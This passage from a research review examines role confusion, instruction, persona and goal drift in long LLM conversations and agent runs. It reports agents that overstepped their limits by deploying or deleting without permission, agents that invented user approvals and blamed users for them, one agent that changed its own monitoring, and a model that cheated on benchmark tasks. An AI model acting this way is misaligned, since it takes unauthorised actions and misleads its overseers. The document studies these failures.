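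The experimenter would build each version at 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 tokens by lengthening the folder listings that follow, without adding any turns. The model would answer two questions in separate runs: "Where are the 2023 backups?" and "Who said that the 2023 backups are already in the archive: the user, the assistant or a tool?" The first question tests memory, because its answer is the same in both versions, and the second tests attribution.

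The sentence may simply sound more like a user, which would push the model towards "user" in both versions. The signal-detection measure d′, which Ranjan and colleagues used for supplied and invented words, allows for this. Here H is the share of "user" answers when the user wrote the sentence, and F is the share when the assistant wrote it. These invented results would count as erosion:

| Tokens | Remembers the archive | H | F | d′ |
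|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 99% | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| 40,000 | 98% | 90% | 15% | 2.3 |
| 400,000 | 97% | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |

The model can still report where the backups are, but it is increasingly unable to tell who said so. If H instead rose to 99% and F to 20% at 400,000 tokens, d′ would be about 3.2, almost the same as at the start, which would indicate mainly a shift in bias toward answering "user". The experiment should use many different sentences, since one might happen to be easy to attribute.

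The experiment would be cheap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, a researcher would need about 430 conversations at each length. Asking one question about each conversation at all three lengths would take about 190 million input tokens, which would cost roughly $1,900 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million. Asking the second question too would at most double the cost.

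The same conversations could also test whether the model acts on the speaker's identity, without asking it who said what. The system message would tell the agent to delete a folder only if the user has said that a copy exists. This would permit the agent to delete the backups in the first version but not in the second. If the two deletion rates converged as the context grew, the agent might have lost track of the speaker or stopped following the rule. Its answers to the direct question would help distinguish these failures. An agent that correctly named itself as the source of the sentence but still deleted the backups would be failing to follow the rule rather than misattributing the sentence.

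## Drift from instructions and personas in long conversations

A model that can find an old instruction may still stop following it. Researchers test for this by giving a chat model a rule or a character at the start of a conversation and checking its behaviour later. Compliance usually falls, sometimes within ten turns, but how far depends heavily on the conversation's content. These experiments measure instruction drift and persona drift, so they provide only indirect evidence about role boundaries.

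### Characters that fade into the default assistant

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 4 to 49 billion parameters. A system message told the model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, and a control version assigned no character. In half the conversations the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the other half the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as asking for a shortbread recipe.

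The researchers cut each conversation at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each cut, so any change in the answers had to come from the preceding conversation. Another model scored most of the answers.

As the conversations went on, the replies matched the character's knowledge and style less closely and stayed in character less consistently. The decline was significant by round 7 with ordinary requests, but only in the final rounds of the interviews. This gap remained when the researchers compared the two kinds of conversation at equal token counts, so length alone cannot explain it. However, answers to test questions about the character's history and expertise got worse in both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them.

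The characters became more like the default assistant. Their personality test scores moved towards those of the same model with no character. The word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default ones, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston, had declined 41% by the last round. Responses to harmful requests also changed. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds.

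The longest conversations filled at most 73% of a model's context window, so none of this was due to text falling out of the context. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant. Models followed new instructions more reliably than the old one. On a test of explicit constraints in the latest message, their accuracy did not differ significantly from its starting level at most points in the conversation, although it declined gradually in the conversations with ordinary requests.

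Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Four judge models rated each set of four messages for 18 symptoms, with a total score between 0 and 54. In 200 conversations without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

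Changes of topic may explain part of that fall. The judges saw only the latest four messages, so a student who had already described losing their homework could score lower without breaking character. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' spontaneous behaviour drifted but they still answered direct questions in keeping with the persona, which suggests they had not lost the description. The earlier work found negligible drift for students with mild symptoms. This would fit with characters drifting towards the model's default behaviour, since these students were already close to it.

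Some results look like drift but are equally compatible with a constant rate of failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoleBreak*, tested nine spoken-dialogue systems in role-plays that averaged 21.6 turns. The best system first broke character at turn 10.4 on average. If a system has the same chance p of failing at every turn, and a conversation of n turns without a failure counts as n, the expected turn of the first failure is approximately:

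(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

With n = 21.6 and p = 8%, this gives 10.4. The scenarios also pressure the character at chosen points. The result shows that a long role-play is likely to contain a failure, but it doesn't show that the risk per turn increases.

### Earlier replies as precedents

When a model stops following an instruction, the replies that break it stay in the context and may make further violations more likely. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of conversation length. They put one of 28 instructions in the first user message, such as to respond in bullet points or never to use the word "hate". They then filled the conversation to 10, 25 or 50 turns with unrelated questions and scripted answers, which were ordinary, edited to obey the instruction, or edited to break it. The model then answered a new question itself.

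The table shows how often Llama 3 70B complied. The last two rows come from conversations that never stated the instruction.

| Earlier replies | Instruction stated | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | Yes | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| All disobey | Yes | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| All obey | No | 50.7% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary | No | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.4% |

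The three kinds of conversation were almost equally long at a given number of turns, but going from 10 turns to 50 lowered compliance by about 6 percentage points after obedient replies and 43 after disobedient ones. After obedient replies, the model also followed style rules that nobody had stated, 42% of the time at 10 turns and 58% at 50. After ordinary replies, it followed them 6% and 3% of the time.

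Bans give a model less to imitate in its earlier replies, because a reply that avoids the word "hate" looks like any other reply, so tests with bans come closer to showing the effect of length alone. One group of instructions mostly banned words or letters. For that group, when every earlier reply obeyed the rule, stating the rule raised Llama 3 70B's compliance by 19 points at 10 turns but only 7 at 50. The benefit also shrank in the other three models, although each figure rests on 150 trials. This supports the suspicion that tests with rules such as "always reply in French" understate how quickly a prohibition loses its effect.

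One lapse can be enough to start a decline. In another test, Robinette and colleagues inserted a single disobedient reply into an otherwise obedient conversation and let the model continue for a few turns before testing it. At 25 turns, Gemma 2 27B followed rules about style only 9% of the time, compared with 66% when all the earlier replies were scripted and obedient. Llama 3 70B barely changed, following them 89% of the time with the lapse and 92% without it. The comparison is imperfect because the model wrote its own replies after the inserted lapse, so it could add further lapses.

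If the file-management agent once deletes a temporary folder without asking and the user says nothing, the agent may be more likely to do so again. It could be copying its own earlier behavior, or it could be inferring from the user's silence that the rule no longer applies. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also used models from 2024 or earlier, kept contexts under 5,000 tokens, and put the instructions in the user message rather than the system message.

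### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift also occurs when there is no assigned character to forget. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. For each character, they averaged the hidden states over the replies in which the model played the part. They also averaged the hidden states for replies in the model's normal manner. The axis is the difference:

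v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the characters)

The projection of a reply's hidden states onto v measures how close the model is to its default manner. As a check, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the characters differed most. This direction was similar to v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model, and ran from fantastical characters to ones like "evaluator" and "consultant".

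Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system message for the model being tested. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the default end. Models moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Every topic had the same turn limit, so the number of turns cannot explain the difference, but the researchers did not match the conversations for length in tokens.

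The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. This evidence is only suggestive because the analysis combined all the topics. A message about grief probably follows other therapy-like messages, so the effect of the latest message is hard to separate from the effect of earlier ones. A better test would be to ask a coding question at the end of a long therapy-like conversation. If the reply returned straight to the default end, the drift would be a response to the latest message rather than something that had accumulated.

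Restricting movement along the axis also changes behaviour, so the axis is more than a passive indicator. Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ and edited the hidden state h in several layers:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, this raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves higher ones unchanged. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

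Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw models playing characters drift towards the default assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from it. The fading influence of a system message could explain the first result but not the second, because the conversations in the second study had no system message. Both results make sense if a model gradually adopts the manner that suits the conversation. It would respond to recipe requests as an assistant, to someone interviewing Lestat as Lestat, and to a distressed user as something more like a confidant.

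The "assistant" on this axis is a character, not a message role, so a model playing a ghost could still identify exactly which messages it wrote. Running a role probe on the same conversations would show whether Assistantness falls along with the projection onto the axis.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

A model can also perform worse over several turns because it commits to an answer too early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compares giving a model a complete task with revealing it one piece at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user may mention the melting only in the fifth and last message. A model that answers before then will say three hours instead of the correct five.

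"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. It used 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Each instruction was split into pieces, which GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, gave over several turns. On average, models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93% to 46%. When the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions to split them was not the main cause of the drop.

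Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each format. Its 90th-percentile score, a measure of its performance on good attempts, fell by 16% on average, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

Laban and Hayashi cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Performance dropped with two pieces, but further cutting made little difference, which suggests that length was not the cause. They attribute the drop mainly to models guessing the missing details, proposing a full solution too soon, and then relying on it after the user has supplied the real details.

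Two variants repeated the user's information. One added a final message that restated all the pieces. In the other, every new message also repeated the earlier pieces. Scores on four of the tasks were as follows:

| How the task arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
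| Each message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss, partly because it gave the model another attempt. The model still scored 14 to 18 points lower than with the single list, even though the latest message contained every requirement in both cases. Distance from the requirements therefore cannot explain the remaining gap. The model's earlier wrong answers are a likely cause. Replacing them with neutral replies such as "Understood" before the restatement would test this.

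Laban and Hayashi also suggest that role confusion is one cause of the drop. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, and a model may mistake its own assumptions for the user's requirements. Task scores cannot confirm this, because a model could correctly identify an assumption as its own and still build on it. An experimenter could test for the confusion directly by listing the user's requirements together with the model's assumptions and asking the model, "Which of these did I tell you?" The models studied all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may differ in newer models.

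### Evidence of a plateau

Some studies find that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B. They compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal:

Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here qₜ is the tested model's probabilities for the next tokens at turn t, and pₜ is GPT-4.1's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. In one eight-turn task, the system message required three formal bullet points while the user kept asking for a more conversational style. In another, the tested model played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated around a steady level.

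To explain this, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays. Without reminders, the fitted values ranged from −0.96 to −1.43, so the data show no build-up of drift over these short conversations. But these values are weak evidence of a restoring force, because b would be −1 even if the divergence were just random noise around a fixed level, where an unusually high value tends to be followed by an ordinary one. The measure would also stay flat if GPT-4.1 and the tested model drifted in the same way.

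Leins and colleagues, whose simulated students were still drifting after 28 messages, offer a possible reason for the different results. The other party in a shopping conversation keeps mentioning things related to the customer's goal, whereas the friend talking to the simulated student never restated the student's persona. Drift can also plateau because the character has already faded into the default assistant.

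### Telling the explanations apart

A model may stop following an early instruction because the instruction receives less attention, because the model copies its own earlier lapses, because it complies with a user who wants something else, or because it confuses which source each piece of text came from. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Cause | Add neutral text | Replace the model's lapses with obedient replies | Remove the user's conflicting requests | Ask who gave the instruction |
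|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Compliance falls | Little change | Little change | Usually correct |
| Imitation of its own replies | Little change | Compliance recovers | Little change | Correct |
| Yielding to the user | Little change | Little change | Compliance recovers | Correct |
| Confusion about sources | Compliance falls if length causes the confusion | Depends on which messages it confuses | Depends on which messages it confuses | Often wrong |

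Robinette and colleagues' edited conversations are close to the test in the third column. They suggest that imitation causes most of the decline for rules about style, while bans also weaken somewhat as conversations grow longer. The simulated users never asked the model to break the rule, so yielding cannot explain these results. Yielding is a better explanation when a user keeps asking for a conversational style that the system message forbids, which would be a failure of hierarchy.

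The causes are harder to separate in the conversations with fictional characters. A user who asks a model playing the vampire Lestat for a shortbread recipe has not asked it to drop the character, so the model is not simply yielding to the user. Once it has written a few plain answers, dilution and imitation would both produce more of them. Repeating the experiment with every earlier reply rewritten in character would help separate these two causes. If the character still faded, imitation of plain replies could not be the reason.

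Moving the bad examples between roles would help test whether the model confuses sources. Robinette and colleagues put all their disobedient examples under the assistant tag. An experimenter could put the same examples in tool results instead. For the file-management agent, this might be a log in which another program deletes folders without approval. If only the agent's own past deletions made it more likely to break the rule, the agent would be distinguishing its own record from outside text. If the log had just as much effect, the role tags would give little protection against bad examples. Running both versions at 5,000 and 150,000 tokens would show whether any such protection weakens with length. Asking the agent who deleted the folders, in separate runs at each length, would show whether misattribution accompanies that weakening.

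## Separating role errors from accumulated mistakes in long agent runs

An agent trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, differs a lot from the chats in most drift experiments. The user may write one message at the start and nothing more for hours. Almost everything after that is tool output or the model's own text, and most steps depend on earlier ones. The file-management agent has to list the folders correctly before it can compare them, and compare them correctly before it can choose which to delete. Long runs would therefore fail more often than short ones even if agents never confused a user with a tool, so a falling success rate is poor evidence of role erosion.

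### How small errors compound

Suppose each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = r^H

If r is 0.99, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks, although it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. If r is 0.999, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks.

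Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that fails at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten failures completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, the same as an agent that fails at 0.1% of steps and fixes none. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which most agents have little ability to detect and undo an early error, so it affects everything that follows.

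Role errors are hard to detect from success rates. Suppose 1% of steps fail, 0.9% from ordinary mistakes and 0.1% from role errors. Eliminating the role errors would raise the success rate of 100-step runs from 36.6% to 40.5%, and a researcher would need about 2,400 runs with role errors and 2,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Success rates also can't show whether role errors become more common during a run. If their rate rose steadily from 0.05% to 0.15%, the final success rate would be almost the same as with a constant 0.1%.

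### Nine models on four tasks

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures how success falls as the number of steps grows. It covers 10,664 trajectories from nine models, six open (1.2 to 671 billion parameters) and three proprietary. In three of the four tasks, the model received a series of operations: updating account balances, tracking the value of one variable among distractions, or editing a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, it had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each node to find the next. A program checked every result exactly.

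Mittal compared three possible shapes for the decline, and r^H fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, success stayed high up to some number of steps and then collapsed. String editing had the steepest decline of the three tasks with supplied operations, because one wrong edit spoils all the later ones. The results for ToolQA were worse still:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
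|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

A constant per-step success rate r does not fit these figures. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of 8-step tasks, so with a constant r it should have completed 0.87², or 76%, of 16-step tasks, but it completed 13%. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, so small differences mean little. But the fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance, so something other than steady compounding made the longer runs fail.

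Across long trajectories in general, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The model could have become less reliable as it worked, or earlier mistakes could have caused later ones. Once an account balance is wrong, later balances will be wrong too, even if the model does the remaining arithmetic correctly. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error. To test whether the model had become less reliable, an experimenter could correct the balances partway through and compare the next step with the same step in a fresh run.

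In 21% of trajectories, the model wrote at least one turn that the software could not parse as a valid action. Longer runs were more likely to contain such a turn, as they would be even if the risk were the same at every turn. Some of these turns might be role errors, such as a made-up tool result or user message, but Mittal did not sort them by type.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the cause of the decline is still of interest.

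### Steps or context length

To separate the number of steps from the length of the context, Mittal ran three versions of the three tasks with supplied operations, all on the same problems. The natural version gave one operation per turn and kept the full history. The compressed version kept the same turns but gave the model only a recent part of the history and a carried-over record of the current state. The padded version put every operation in a single message.

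The natural version did best at every length. Mittal fitted a slope to the log-odds of success for each doubling of the number of steps:

| Version | Slope | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 36% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 33% |

The compressed version declined significantly faster than the natural one (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶). Mittal concludes that step count rather than context length drives the decline.

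The experiment doesn't establish this because, by Mittal's own account, compression also removed the model's earlier reasoning. The shorter context might have helped, while losing that reasoning did more harm. The result is a good reason not to cut off an agent's history crudely, but a fair test of length would keep the operations and reasoning the same and add neutral text. When Du and colleagues added such text to exam problems, accuracy fell. Mittal's runs also had at most 32 operations, which probably produce much less context than an agent builds up in hours of work.

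The padded version offers a clue about role confusion that Mittal does not discuss. It puts every operation in one message, so the model has no alternating user and assistant turns to confuse. If role confusion had caused much of the decline, success should have fallen more slowly in this version, but it fell at about the same rate (p = 0.51), though from a lower starting point. This counts against role confusion as a major cause in these tasks, but none of them required the model to decide whose instructions to follow.

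Mittal also projects success rates for longer tasks from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, giving 42% for 8 steps, 30% for 30 and 24% for 100. These figures do not follow from the formula, since 0.61⁸ is only 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Mittal may have raised each model's reliability to the power of the number of steps before averaging. If 42% of the combinations of model and task were perfectly reliable and the rest had a per-step reliability of 0.33, the mean would be 0.61 and average success over 8 steps would be 42%. But the paper does not explain the calculation, and an average of near-perfect and very unreliable cases would not describe a typical agent. The projections are therefore not usable as forecasts.

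### Agents under pressure to change goals

An agent can also carry out every step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal drift, and it is the agent version of the instruction drift seen in long chats. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The system message set a goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured another goal, such as profit, but never a direct instruction to switch.

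The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal. Then:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(under pressure)

with any negative result counted as zero. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2.

When the system message only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 trading quarters. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Also telling agents in the system message that this was their "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift. The goal was about equally far back in the context in both cases, so distance cannot explain the difference. The agents may have treated the plainer version as open to revision when stakeholders objected.

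In a harder test, the system message told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then minimise emissions. Longer first phases caused more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept investing according to its goal in all 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks in the most difficult condition. The other models were also generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

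To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model and rose little with length, so distance from the system message was not the main cause. In another version, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose as these strings accumulated, and the models that had drifted more in the original test tended to be more affected.

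This suggests that agents were imitating their own past behaviour, as chat models do after disobedient replies. The evidence is limited, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also cannot call its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it has not adopted another goal.

Swapping histories between models gave weaker evidence that reasoning about the goal affects drift. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a first phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to make some wrong investments when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were not significant.

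Newer agents seem to have the same weakness. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models asked to maximise a hedge fund's profits held to the goal well under pressure. But when given a history in which a weaker agent had drifted from the goal, they often adopted the drift. They might have mistaken the other agent's choices for their own, or recognised that they were another agent's and followed them anyway.

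No published goal-drift experiment appears to separate source confusion from imitation. Arike and colleagues came closest by asking agents, at the end of a run, to state their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a misaligned goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. But they did not ask who had set the goal, so an agent that answered "maximise profit" might have mistaken a stakeholder's email for an instruction or been stuck in the first phase, which the system message had ordered.

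Another complication is that the emails arrived inside user messages. An agent that followed them may have read the role correctly but misjudged whether the email carried the user's authority. Returning the same emails as results from an inbox tool would help test this. If the agents drifted just as much, the user tag would have little effect on how much they deferred to the emails.

Other long runs fail without any rival goal. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task followed a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated unproductive actions, although the relevant information was still in the context. This failure is closer to instruction drift than to confusion about who had set the objective.

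### What current agents can finish

Agents now complete long tasks, which they could not do if they quickly lost track of their instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty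 and colleagues, 2026).

The horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the human completion times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

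Agents also do worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. For 80% success, the estimated horizon is 33 times the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

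If an agent can complete week-long tasks, the errors that ruin a task must be rare. If such a task takes 1,000 dependent steps and the agent succeeds half the time, these errors can occur at no more than about 0.07% of steps on average. That figure includes all ruinous errors, not only role errors.

However, it may not apply to very long contexts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people and take fewer actions. A harness may also summarise or restart the context, so the model never has to read the whole trajectory at once.

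METR's repeated runs suggest that random slips are not the main reason for failure. METR gives an agent six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, near the limit of GPT-5's ability, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had made independent, fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human time, all six attempts would have had the same outcome in only 3% to 7% of tasks. Its failures must have depended largely on the task, perhaps because some tasks needed a skill it lacked or produced a confusing tool result that misled it every time.

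Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly changed as the time people need for a task rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but increased steadily outside that range. This is another reason not to treat human time as a count of equally risky steps.

The greatest limitation for studying roles is the definition of success. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check their results, so an agent rarely needs to distinguish a user's later approval from a line in a log. If the file-management agent deleted the backups without permission, a test that checked only free disk space would record a success. The measured horizon can also depend heavily on how forbidden shortcuts are scored. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks: about 11 hours if cheating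 counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

### Testing one decision late in a run

To separate role errors from accumulated mistakes, researchers could stop recorded runs just before an important decision. Suppose the file-management agent has worked for 150,000 tokens and is about to decide whether to delete the backups. The researchers would first correct any factual errors in the record, such as a wrong folder size. They would then put permission to delete in either a user message or a tool result, let the agent continue, and compare its choices with those it makes in a short context containing the same instructions and facts.

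If the agent obeyed the tool result only in the long context, either the role boundary or the original prohibition would have weakened. If the uncorrected agent made an unauthorised deletion but the corrected agent waited for the user at both lengths, an earlier factual mistake would be the more likely cause of the deletion.

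## Reports of invented and misattributed user messages

Since early 2026, users of coding agents have reported agents acting on messages the users never wrote, and sometimes insisting afterwards that the users wrote them. This looks like the plainest form of role confusion. The reports come from real work rather than experiments, and few include the exact text the model received, so it is often unclear whether the model or the harness was at fault, and whether the length of the session contributed.

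### What users saw

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January. In one, Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst typos or errors. The agent found five real ones. It then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

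In the other case, the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check the other routes manually.

Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects cases from other people. One Reddit user reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", apparently about a server with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given the order. In another case, Daniel Janus was using Claude Code to translate a language-analysis program from Haskell to Clojure. The agent asked whether to record its changes in the project's history ("Shall I commit this progress?"). After several background commands finished, it wrote an approval in Janus's name and treated it as real. The model was probably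 Claude Opus 4.6, which Janus names in *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude* in connection with an earlier translation.

In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reports seeing the problem in unattended agents that checked on AI training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agents sometimes wrote themselves a message beginning with "Human:" and obeyed it, even when that meant changing how they monitored the runs. This happened with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

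The editor Cursor, which has a built-in agent, produced more elaborate messages. RYSH233 (2026), in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it as my input*, reports that an agent running Opus 4.7 had offered a choice of A, B or C. A message saying "I choose B" in Chinese then appeared, with a date, a time and the tags Cursor puts around a user's text. The agent responded as though the user had chosen. In a second Cursor report, *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation after completed response* (2026), the same model finished a reply and started working again about five seconds later. Its reasoning mentioned a message from the user about an interruption, but the user had sent nothing.

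### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The model may write a user message inside its own reply. The harness may insert a message that nobody wrote, or mislabel a real one. The model may also misread a correct label later.

A screenshot isn't enough to tell these apart, because the harness that may have mislabelled the message also controls what appears on the screen. Telling them apart requires a raw log of everything the harness sent to the model and everything the model generated, plus a record of what the user typed.

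| Explanation | Where the words first appear in the log | Their label when the model next reads them |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a user message | In the model's output | Assistant, unless the harness relabels them |
| The harness inserts or mislabels a message | In the input, with no matching entry from the keyboard | User |
| The model misreads a correct label | Anywhere | Correct, but the model names or acts on another source |

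In Dwyer's first case, something produced the words "Please deploy", and the agent later attributed them to Dwyer. If the harness had put those words back into the context under the user tag, the agent correctly read a false label. The model itself made the attribution error if the words were still under the assistant tag. Dwyer's published screenshots don't show which happened.

Dwyer blamed the harness, reasoning that the model would not be so confident that the user had spoken unless the message was labeled as the user's. This argument is weak because role probes suggest that the style of a text can outweigh its tags when a model identifies the speaker, and "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write. Dwyer later added that people had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. A fault in Claude Code could not explain those problems,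 although they might have different causes.

### Faults in the harness

In both threads, Cursor's staff confirmed that the unwanted continuations came from a component of their software that appended "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off" to conversations in which the reply was already complete. A model that responds to such a message is carrying out a request that the software put in the user's turn, so it has not confused any roles.

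Claude Code had a more dangerous fault of this kind. According to Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.183, from June 2026, the program had been treating scheduled tasks and webhook deliveries (automatic messages from other software) as keyboard input, so such a delivery could approve an action awaiting the user's permission. The new version classifies both as task notifications, which can't approve anything in auto mode.

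User messages can also be mislabeled as coming from an AI. Another Anthropic release fixed a Claude Code fault that affected subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a task. When users typed a message while viewing a running subagent, Claude Code attributed it to the main agent. A user's prohibition could therefore have looked like advice from another agent.

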